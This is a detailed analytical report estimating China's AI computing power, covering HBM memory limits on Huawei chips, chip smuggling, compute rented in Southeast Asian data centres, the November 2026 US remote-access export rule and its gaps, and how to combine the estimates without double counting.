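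CXMT's wafer allocation is the more important unknown. Wang and colleagues expect the company to process about 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028 and assign 100,000 of them, a fifth, to HBM. If CXMT used half of its wafers for HBM, Huawei's annual output at 2028 yields would rise from about 1 million H100e to about 2.5 million.

CXMT has little commercial reason to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM faster. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide, earns higher margins than HBM, and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's stock-market prospectus does not mention HBM. Beijing could order a faster conversion, but Wang and colleagues already include government pressure in their figure of 100,000. CXMT would also need more of the specialised equipment used for the conversion.

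Yield matters as much as allocation for HBM output. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If CXMT matched SK Hynix's overall yield of 70%, the same wafers would produce almost three times as much HBM. Epoch AI already assumes some improvement in yield in its forecast for 2028.

Some recent announcements seem like reasons to change these forecasts. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei has moved its Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a Huawei memory design with twice the data-pin density of Samsung's and SK hynix's current products. According to *華為攻HBM晶片叫陣韓廠*, from the Taiwanese news site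 聯合新聞網, Huawei will present the design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, and the design bonds five wafers together, which requires very precise alignment.

Neither announcement makes more memory available in the near term. A faster 960 would give Huawei more computing power per chip, but HBM supply would still limit how many it could build. A conference paper about a memory design does not show when a factory could produce it in volume.

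### Slower memory and smuggled memory

Huawei could avoid the HBM limit by making more chips like the 950PR. Each additional million would add about 505,000 H100e and take roughly 4,000 more SMIC wafers a month at the low yield in the table, so SMIC probably has room for them. If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month to 950 dies, Huawei could package almost 5 million chips a year, or about 2.4 million H100e, as long as CXMT could supply the slower memory these chips use.

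The H100e figure would make those chips look better than they are. A 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C, so it would be much slower at generating long answers. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, according to Epoch AI, though a severe enough shortage could change that.

Smuggling is the other way around the limit, and evidence about its scale is thin. Epoch AI bases its estimate on unusually high revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly supplied restricted HBM to China. It assumes this revenue came from smuggled memory priced at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the two companies' revenue had returned to normal. But in June 2026 Wang and colleagues reported that Chinese firms were still obtaining HBM3 through foreign offices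 and partner companies. Some intermediaries ship partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips, and the buyers remove the HBM and put it on Chinese chips.

Epoch AI also tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. Huawei's output rises from just under 1 million H100e to about 11 million, which is still only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, over 200 times the value of the smuggled HBM in its 2026 estimate.

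Huawei might not have enough logic dies to use that much memory. The Ascend 960 is meant to be twice as fast as the 950 on the same SMIC process, so it probably needs about twice as much silicon, equivalent to four of the 950's dies. At the low yield in the table, eleven million 960s would take around 90,000 wafers a month, more than the 80,000 that Patel and colleagues project for all of SMIC's advanced production in 2027. A 60% yield would reduce that to a little over 50,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that its forecasts become upper limits if logic or packaging runs short before memory does, which could easily happen in the smuggling case.

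## Computing power rented abroad

Huawei's memory shortage matters less to a Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms had access to about 1.03 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in data centres outside China, more than from any other source. The author called the figure "the mother of all uncertainties" and put the range at 600,000 to 1.8 million.

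### Why nobody has a count

American export rules regulated the shipment of chips but did little to regulate who used them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether it covered chips that a Malaysian data centre bought and then rented to a Chinese customer. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Most cloud companies therefore had no reason to apply for a licence or report a Chinese customer. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, but the Commerce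 Department had not put the proposal into force when ChinaTalk published its estimate.

Customs records cannot show whether a chip in Johor serves a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI company, and the large American cloud providers do not disclose what share of their business comes from Chinese customers. Even less is known about neoclouds, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers repeatedly asking neoclouds for access, but could not say how many neoclouds had agreed.

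### ChinaTalk's April simulation

ChinaTalk's estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that, in outline, works like this:

rented compute = (known Chinese projects abroad + capacity rented in other data centres) × multiplier for undiscovered deals

The inputs vary widely in quality. For example, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, says that the Chinese company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. That is roughly 5,800 H100e, less than 1% of ChinaTalk's median.

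| Input | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance at Oracle's site in Johor, Malaysia | Reports of a very large cluster | The largest of any project |
| Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia | Reports of several projects | Wide |
| INF Tech in Indonesia | A confirmed number of chips | Small |
| American, European and other Asian data centres | Tender documents and press reports | Wide |
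| Undiscovered deals | None directly | Set by the author's judgement |

The projects in Southeast Asia contribute most of the total, partly because they use the newest chips. A 40,000-chip Blackwell cluster in Johor would add almost half as much computing power as all 1.5 million H20s in China.

The multiplier for unreported deals is the weakest input, for the same reason that the detection rate is the weakest input in estimates of smuggling. If the known deals came to 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. Better reporting on ByteDance's cluster would make the total for known deals more precise, but it wouldn't show how many deals reporters have missed.

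### An upper and a lower bound

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead estimated the most and the least compute that Chinese companies could be renting. For the upper bound, King started with all AI chips sold worldwide and subtracted those a Chinese customer could not rent.

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | about 20 million |
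| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | about 16 million |
| Remove compute set aside for US frontier labs | about 11 million |
| Sort through Nvidia's smaller customers | about 9 million |

The result, 9 million H100e, is all the computing power available for rent. Chinese companies could reach it only if no one else rented anything, so it is an upper limit and is little help in estimating the likely amount. ChinaTalk's median is about 11% of that limit.

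King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the total from deals that journalists have reported. King thinks the true number is probably close to this bound if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 1.5 times King's lower bound, and the top of ChinaTalk's range is about 2.7 times that bound.

The lower bound is also somewhat uncertain. Some of the reported deals are for data centres that are still being built, and King writes that China is "renting, or will be renting" a sizable amount of compute in Malaysia. Contracts can also be cancelled. According to ChinaTalk, Tencent had reportedly arranged to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years, but Oracle called off the deal in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concern. If those were Blackwell chips, the lease was equivalent to about 250,000 H100e, more than a third of King's lower bound. ChinaTalk's April range starts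 at 600,000, slightly below King's figure, which leaves some room for projects that turn out smaller than reported.

### The revised estimate of November 2026

Using a new model, ChinaTalk estimated in November that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's supply, down from more than a third in April. But its estimate of the amount of rented compute rose slightly, to about 1.2 million H100e.

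If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the supply, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. Nearly all of the growth is therefore inside China, where the stock would have risen from 1.8 million to about 4.8 million. At the rates estimated for 2026, Chinese factories, smugglers and licensed H200 sales would have added roughly 1.5 million H100e by November, only about half of that increase. The rest presumably comes from higher estimates of what China already had, most likely of smuggled chips, since several much larger smuggling estimates came out in the autumn.

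The Institute for Progress got a similar share from a smaller total. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the institute estimates a total of 4.6 million H100e for 2026, of which 1 million, or 22%, is rented. The institute expects the rented part to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the new American rule.

By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese added about 700,000 H100e from January to October 2026. If the rented pool is now 1.2 million H100e, it was about 500,000 at the start of the year, unless other rentals ended during that time. The April estimate of 1.03 million was therefore probably too high for that date, perhaps because it included clusters that were planned or under construction, though it would have been about right by late summer.

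About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three locations in Johor, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at Oracle's site in Batam. These sites are easier to check than smuggled chips, since anyone can count buildings and estimate their power supply from satellite images and permits. The concentration may also mean that trackers find huge campuses but often miss smaller deployments, such as a few thousand chips in an ordinary data centre in Frankfurt.

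Another figure suggests that the pool could be larger. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast, made before the new rule, that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts. That implies about 2 gigawatts of leases now. If fully equipped, that capacity could power around 1.5 million H100e using only H100s, or 2.6 million using only B200s. But companies lease space and power before they install chips, and some of the servers may do ordinary cloud work, so 2 gigawatts of leases is consistent with an estimate of 1.2 million H100e.

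### What the November rule requires

BIS filed its rule on remote access for publication on 16 November 2026. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives, or will give, Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule covers customers from Macau and from all countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

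BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 B200s, or slightly more than four standard Blackwell racks, would also reach the threshold. This is far less than a frontier training run needs, and low enough that the threshold could apply to a company that only wants to serve a model to many users. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

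Splitting a rental between buildings does not necessarily avoid the threshold, because BIS adds together the compute at "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work over a network. An operator could still rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers at each of several unconnected sites. But replacing the present pool would take more than 1,600 such sites, and none of them could train a frontier model.

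The rule makes chip exporters do much of the customer checking. An exporter must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese persons own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a violation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The check extends to the customers' own customers, so a data centre that rents to a Singaporean company may need a licence if that company is training models for a Chinese one.

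The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation before it starts giving Chinese firms remote access above the threshold, even if it bought the chips years earlier for other customers. Operators that already had such tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS will decide each application individually and expects about a hundred more applications a year.

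The rule's separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia and three other countries applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. Because it is American, a company like Oracle can send chips to its own site in Batam without a licence under this requirement, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Under the other requirement, it needs a licence if Chinese tenants there use more than the threshold.

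The same rule affects some Chinese-designed chips because it removes a procedure that let foreign foundries and packaging companies certify for themselves that a Chinese customer's chip was not restricted. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have started pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk has not estimated how much compute China will lose as a result.

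### Gaps in the rule

The BIS remote-access rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of advanced chips at non-US sites, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Chinese companies have probably rented some compute in the United States already, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks they prefer other countries because the US government has more legal and practical ability to collect intelligence on its own soil.

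A larger gap may be the exemption for recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. Operators must report compute that Chinese companies use exclusively for this purpose, but they do not need a licence for it. McGuire warned that a broad reading of the exemption would create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks that company is probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to recommend videos, but the same chips could train a language model when fewer people are watching. BIS would have to find a way to distinguish the two uses.

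A shell company can also answer customer checks on behalf of the real tenant. Megaspeed was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia from Bridge, and on paper it would have been an ordinary Singaporean customer. It is now under criminal investigation over alleged diversion.

The penalty for existing operators is losing access to future exports. That is a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips, but much less serious for an operator that already has all the chips it needs for a five-year lease. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not say which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

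BIS claims that some of these arrangements were already illegal. It reads the 2023 rule as covering any export for which a Chinese company was the buyer or remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute, and it advises the companies involved to report themselves. This reading would apply to much of the capacity in Johor if a single Chinese tenant uses most of the compute at each site, but it is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that cloud services were not subject to its rules.

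A court might also find that BIS lacks the power to regulate cloud services at all. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it that power. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl, but it has not become law. The Carnegie Endowment is more confident about BIS's authority and argues that BIS could always have attached conditions to chip exports. The two views are compatible, because a condition on a chip export is easier to defend than a rule on what an operator does with chips it already owns.

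Enforcement of the remote-access rule will depend on politics as much as law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule vigorously, and its estimate of how many months the rule would set China back depends most on how vigorously it is enforced.

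BIS has nevertheless shown that it can stop capacity from growing. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms use abroad. BIS returned all the applications without approving them.

### Whether rented compute belongs in the total

An analyst who wants to know what China could do in a confrontation with the United States has good reasons to leave rented chips out of the estimate. Beijing does not control them. Washington could press a handful of operators to disconnect their Chinese tenants, and the Oracle lease shows that it can sometimes do so without a formal order. Malaysia's government could help considerably, because so much of the capacity is in Johor. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have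 to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Rented chips are also easier to observe, at least in principle. The operator knows how many chips a tenant has, how much power they use and how long they run, none of which an outsider can learn about a cluster in Inner Mongolia. Chinese companies' preference for renting outside the United States suggests that they take the risk of being observed seriously.

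The case for including rented chips is that Chinese developers already use them for their most important work. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. White House adviser Michael Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, the Korea Times reports. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, found signs that four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Those chips could have been smuggled instead of rented, so the analysis does not show how much of the work happened abroad.

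Rented chips also come in larger clusters than most Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk's November model estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of all compute but a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models. This reverses ChinaTalk's April position that delays in communicating with distant data centres would probably rule out large-scale training. That position was mistaken, because the chips in a training run, which have to exchange data very quickly, are all in the same building in Johor, and an engineer in Shenzhen only has to start the job and download the result. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle, as a reader commented under the April article.

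A cut-off does not affect models already trained. A developer can quickly copy a finished model's weights to China and run the model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Even the 90 days that BIS has allowed existing operators are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a hundred thousand H100s.

How much the rented chips matter therefore depends on how long access lasts. If every Chinese tenant lost access on 17 February 2027, the 1.2 million rented H100e would be available for three months of the rule's first year, providing as much compute as 300,000 available all year. If the stock inside China stayed at 4.8 million H100e, rented chips would then supply about 6% of that year's compute instead of 20%. If the operators obtained licences or ignored the deadline, the share would stay near 20%.

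The table shows the published totals with and without rented compute.

| Estimate | With rented compute, H100e | Without it, H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 1.8 million (1.1–3.0 million) | 36% |
| The same, with King's lower bound for rentals | 2.5 million | 1.8 million | 27% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 4.6 million | 3.6 million | 22% |
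| ChinaTalk, November 2026 (implied by its shares) | about 6 million | about 4.8 million | 20% |

In the first row, the low and high ends of the range without rented compute are the sums of the low and high ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for the other three parts. Leaving out rented chips lowers each total by at most 1.2 million H100e. Estimates of how much compute China has at home now differ by more than that, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million in the second-to-last column.

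## Adding the parts without counting anything twice

ChinaTalk's four parts add up to about 2.84 million H100e, which it rounds to 2.8 million. The parts use different kinds of evidence and have different end dates, and some chips could be counted in more than one part. The ranges are harder to combine than the medians.

### The ledger

To add the parts properly, an analyst picks one date, one unit and one boundary, and then gives each chip a single row according to where it is on that date. Location works better than history for this. A chip may have passed through five companies in three countries, but it can only be in one place at a time. The sorting goes like this:

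1. If the chip is outside China and a Chinese firm is using it, it goes in the rented row. That includes chips in a Chinese firm's own data centre abroad.
2. If the chip is in China and a Chinese company designed it, it goes in the made-in-China row, wherever its dies and memory came from.
3. If the chip is in China and a foreign company designed it, it goes in the legal row if the seller was allowed to send it there at the time, and in the smuggled row if not.

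Here is ChinaTalk's count in that form:

| Row | Latest chips counted | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | April 2025 | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | December 2025 | 452,000 | 16% |
| Made in China | December 2025, or mid-2025 for some small designers | 904,000 | 32% |
| Inside China, subtotal | | 1,816,000 | 64% |
| Rented abroad | Spring 2026 | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Total | | 2,842,000 | 100% |

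The rows have different dates. The early cut-off for legal purchases has little effect on the total, because sales had almost stopped by then. The date of the rented row matters more, because ChinaTalk's later count of overseas sites suggests that the rented pool was only about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2026. With that figure, the total for the end of 2025 would be 2.3 million.

Reports of deals make this worse, since they often describe chips that nobody has installed. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* describes a proposed loan of $480 million to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Bankers paused work on it after the November rule. The AI developer Moonshot has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. A cluster of 8,000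 would be about 20,000 H100e, but it should not be counted on the basis of talks alone.

Any H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong are best listed on a separate line outside the total, because Chinese data centres can't use them until Beijing lets them into the mainland. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* suggests that Beijing could let them trickle in to ease the shortage. If the reported 600,000 are really there, they would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total.

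Gaming and workstation cards raise a similar question. Chinese companies bought more than 1 million of them from Nvidia in 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarises, but ChinaTalk's count excludes this kind of hardware. Because the cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, they can reasonably be left out of an estimate of what China could train, but they probably belong in an estimate of how many users it could serve. Chinese customers have also ordered more than 6 million of a newer card, the RTX Pro 5500. That is at least twice as many as Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027, so most of those orders can't be filled any time soon.

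### Where one chip could appear twice

| Possible double count | Amount at stake | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed's imports, as both smuggled and rented | 111,000 H100e missing, perhaps 190,000 on site | Smuggled if in China, rented if on site and used by Chinese firms |
| One shipment in both a diversion report and a resale report | About 9,000 H100e, perhaps 44,000 more | Count once, as smuggled |
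| Smuggled chips inside a market survey | Up to 678,000 chips in IDC's half-year count | Use the survey as a check only |
| Stockpiled high-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 280,000 Ascend 910Cs | Leave out until Huawei finishes the chips |
| Chinese-designed chips made abroad | About 1 million chips in 2026 | Count once, as made in China |
| Chips that one Chinese firm rents to another inside China | Unknown | Count once, with the owner |

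Megaspeed is the hardest of these to settle. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Epoch AI treats 50,000 (111,000 H100e) as possibly smuggled. If the 86,000 that Nvidia found on site have the same mix of models, they come to about 190,000 H100e. Putting all 136,000 chips in the smuggled row and the capacity of the Malaysian data centres in the rented row would count those 190,000 H100e twice, an error equal to almost 7% of ChinaTalk's total.

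Moving chips between the smuggled and rented rows does not change the total. If Nvidia is right that it has since found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips, up to 111,000 H100e should leave the smuggled row. If Chinese firms are using those chips, they should be added to the rented row; otherwise, the total falls.

The newer allegations may overlap. Megaspeed reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and a New York Times investigation found that Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, had shipped more than $5 billion of US technology. ChinaTalk reports both figures. But Epoch AI notes that Aivres was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers, so the two figures may include some of the same servers. If so, adding them to get $12.5 billion would count those servers twice.

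The overlap between diversion and resale is easier to handle. A chip sold through a broker can leave evidence both when it is diverted and when it is resold. The five cases that appear in both of Epoch AI's lists total about 9,000 H100e. The chips in the Financial Times report total about 44,000 and may overlap with those in the Supermicro indictment. However, the newspaper also mentioned Dell and Asus machines and didn't give the share of each. Adding Epoch AI's two estimates instead of averaging them would give 1.23 million H100e rather than 660,000.

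IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia accelerators for the first half of 2026 may include smuggled chips, so adding it to the smuggled row could count some Blackwell chips twice. Customs data create the same risk for Chinese-designed chips. According to Tom's Hardware, China's supply of its own chips could reach 3.5 million in 2026, including about 1 million made overseas. The overseas-made chips may appear as imports even though their designers have already counted them as sales.

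Stockpiled memory belongs with future chip production. Epoch AI treats Huawei's foreign HBM, including smuggled HBM, as an input to the chips Huawei will make. An analyst who counted the roughly 220,000 H100e that this memory could supply as part of the stock at the end of 2025, and then added Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output, would count those chips twice. Finished chips in a warehouse belong in the current stock because they could be used as soon as someone installs them. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and any of those inside China should be counted.

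Adding up compute company by company can count chips rented within China twice, once in the cloud company's fleet and again in the tenant's compute. MiniMax, another AI developer, leases capacity both in China and abroad. ChinaTalk avoids double counting by tallying chips by sale.

Comparisons with the United States also need correcting for rented chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them, so a chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance counts as Oracle's. Comparing that American figure with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million therefore counts the rented chips on both sides. The million rented chips are over a third of China's total, but subtracting them from the American side changes that figure little, since Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners hold over 70% of the world's compute, or more than 14 million H100e.

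### Why medians do not simply add

ChinaTalk's total is the sum of four medians, which isn't quite the same as the median of the total. Suppose each of two smuggling rings independently moved 1,000 chips with 60% probability and 10,000 with 40% probability. Each ring's median is 1,000. There is only a 36% chance that both moved the smaller number, so the median for the two together is 11,000 rather than 2,000.

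Real estimates are less extreme, but they have the same kind of long upper tail. Epoch AI's medians for smuggling are 159,000 H100e in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. These add up to 639,000, but its median for the two years combined is 663,000. ChinaTalk's 452,000 for smuggled chips is a sum of medians for the same two years. If each year's estimate is lognormal with ChinaTalk's median and spread, and the errors are independent, the combined median is about 490,000.

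The effect is smaller for the total. If each of the four parts follows a lognormal distribution, the total's median is about 2.9 million and its mean is about 3.0 million. Both are slightly above ChinaTalk's figure, but the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the larger parts.

### The range of the total

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The low ends of its four parts add up to 1.75 million and the high ends to 4.8 million, which matches the published range after rounding. Adding the ends gives a correct 90% range only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction and by a similar degree. If the errors were independent, the chance that all four true values fall below their low ends would be 5% to the fourth power, or about one in 160,000.

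The table uses a lognormal curve for each part, with 90% of the probability inside ChinaTalk's range. The standard deviation measures how far the true value is likely to be from the average. Its square, the variance, is useful because adding the variances of independent quantities gives the variance of their total.

| Part | ChinaTalk's range, thousand H100e | Average | Standard deviation | Share of total variance |
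|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally | 395–570 | 478 | 53 | 1% |
| Smuggled | 194–1,345 | 607 | 391 | 47% |
| Made in China | 560–1,100 | 802 | 166 | 8% |
| Rented abroad | 600–1,800 | 1,099 | 377 | 44% |
| Total, if independent | about 2,200–4,000 | 2,985 | 571 | 100% |

If the errors are independent, the total ranges from about 2.2 million to 4.0 million, which is 40% narrower than the published range. The lognormal fit is rough and puts the median for Chinese-made chips at 785,000, because ChinaTalk's median of 904,000 is much nearer the top of its range than a lognormal curve allows. Keeping ChinaTalk's medians and taking only the spread from its ranges gives nearly the same total range, but rented chips then contribute 47% of the variance and smuggled chips 40%. With either method, rented and smuggled chips together account for around nine tenths of the variance.

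Better data on legal sales would therefore hardly narrow the estimate. If Nvidia published exact figures for every chip it sold to China, the standard deviation of the total would fall from 571,000 to 568,000. Exact figures for rented compute alone would lower it to 428,000, and exact figures for smuggling alone to about 416,000. Data-centre operators already know how much they rent to Chinese firms, so the rented part would probably be easier to measure than the smuggled part.

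### Which errors go together

The errors in the smuggling and rental estimates are not fully independent. A tighter American rule gives Chinese firms a reason to smuggle more and rent more, as probably happened when Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. An analyst who underestimates how badly those firms wanted chips will set both estimates too low. Both also depend on a guess about how much activity goes undetected, so if journalists find a smaller share of it than analysts suppose, both will be too low.

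Some errors partly offset each other. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's list of approved buyers more than halved the number of authorised Asian customers, which encouraged Chinese groups to lease instead of using other routes, including smuggling. An analyst who misses a shift like that will put too much compute in one row and too little in the other. The Megaspeed chips could cause the same kind of error. Errors in the estimate of Chinese production may also partly offset errors in the other rows, because if Huawei made fewer chips than ChinaTalk thinks, its customers had more reason to get compute from other sources.

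Correlation measures how closely two errors move together, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. It enters the calculation as an extra term:

variance of the total = sum of the four variances + 2 × correlation × 391,000 × 377,000

The two large numbers are the standard deviations for smuggled and rented chips. The formula leaves out links between the other parts, but these links matter much less because those parts have small standard deviations.

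| How the errors are linked | Approximate 90% range, H100e |
|---|---|
| All four parts high or low together, as in ChinaTalk's range | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Smuggled and rented tend to err in the same direction (correlation 0.5) | 2.1–4.3 million |
| All four independent | 2.2–4.0 million |
| Smuggled and rented tend to err in opposite directions (correlation −0.5) | 2.4–3.8 million |

Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably positive because the estimates share guesswork about undetected activity. ChinaTalk's evidence therefore reasonably supports a range of about 2.1 million to 4.3 million. The range ChinaTalk published is too wide for that evidence, though one that was too narrow would be a riskier mistake.

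### Swapping in other estimates

Replacing one part at a time shows how much the total depends on each source.

| Change to the ledger | Total, H100e |
|---|---|
| None | 2.84 million |
| Epoch AI's 660,000 for smuggled chips | 3.05 million |
| Corrected conversion rates for the MI308X and for A100s smuggled in 2024 | 2.79 million |
| Huawei output of 200,000 chips a year, the US government's figure for 2025 | 2.36 million |
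| 500,000 H100e of rented compute, the likely level at the start of 2026 | 2.32 million |

Epoch AI's smuggling figure adds about 7% to the total and moves the independent range to about 2.3–4.3 million. With this figure, smuggling contributes about half of the variance. Both Epoch AI's figure and ChinaTalk's draw on the CNAS (2025) estimate for 2024.

The two lowest results, which use the lower figures for Huawei and for rented compute, are more worrying. Neither change is extreme, but together they give 1.84 million, near the bottom of ChinaTalk's range. The estimates of Chinese production showed that the lower Huawei figure is hard to reconcile with the amount of memory Chinese firms bought. The lower figure for rented compute is more plausible, so 2.8 million was probably somewhat high for the end of 2025 if the rest of the ledger is right.

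### The published totals side by side

Published totals differ partly because they cover different things. The last column rounds each one to the precision it deserves.

| Estimate | Date | What it includes | Published figure | Worth quoting as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip owners | End of 2025 | Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally, and Huawei's | Just over 5% of world compute | 1 million H100e |
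| Epoch AI, smuggling report | End of 2025 | Legal, Chinese-made and smuggled | About 2 million H100e (implied) | 2 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, April | End of 2025, with rentals to spring 2026 | All four parts | 2.8 million H100e | 3 million H100e |
| Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 2026 | All four parts | 4.6 million H100e | 5 million H100e |
| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | All four parts | About 6 million H100e (implied) | 5 to 7 million H100e |
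| ChinaTalk, November | November 2026 | Only compute usable for frontier training | About 3.6 million H100e (implied) | 4 million H100e |
| IDC and Inspur, in Global Times | Forecast for 2026 | China's "intelligent computing power" | 2,576.5 exaflops | 1 to 3 million H100e |

Most of the gap between the first and third rows comes from differences in what the estimates count. The legal purchases and Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's estimate come to about 1.16 million H100e, or just under 6% of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide, which is close to Epoch AI's "just over 5%". The other 1.7 million in ChinaTalk's total are smuggled, rented or from smaller Chinese designers, all of which Epoch AI's count of owners leaves out.

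IDC's forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026 comes from Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. An exaflop here is 10^18 operations per second, but the article does not give the number format. The forecast equals about 2.6 million H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, where an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, or about 1.3 million in 8-bit. This uncertainty makes the forecast's decimal precision meaningless when comparing it with the other totals. The 87.9% growth rate implies about 1,370 exaflops for 2025. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of that year, about 16% more.

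Percentages can mislead in the same way. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times. In ChinaTalk's November estimate, the overseas share is about a fifth of all compute, or a third of the compute suitable for frontier training. Wang's figure can't be converted into chips without her own total. Thirty percent of ChinaTalk's April total would be about 850,000 H100e, while 30% of its November total would be 1.8 million.

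For most of these totals, an analyst could not defend a second significant digit against the next one up or down. ChinaTalk published an estimate of 2.8 million, and the next day another of its writers described it as about 2.7 million while presenting a demand-side figure of 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the result of both methods as 2.5 to 2.8 million. "About 3 million" covers all of these figures. Among the separate parts, only legal purchases can support a second digit, since their range runs from 395,000 to 570,000.

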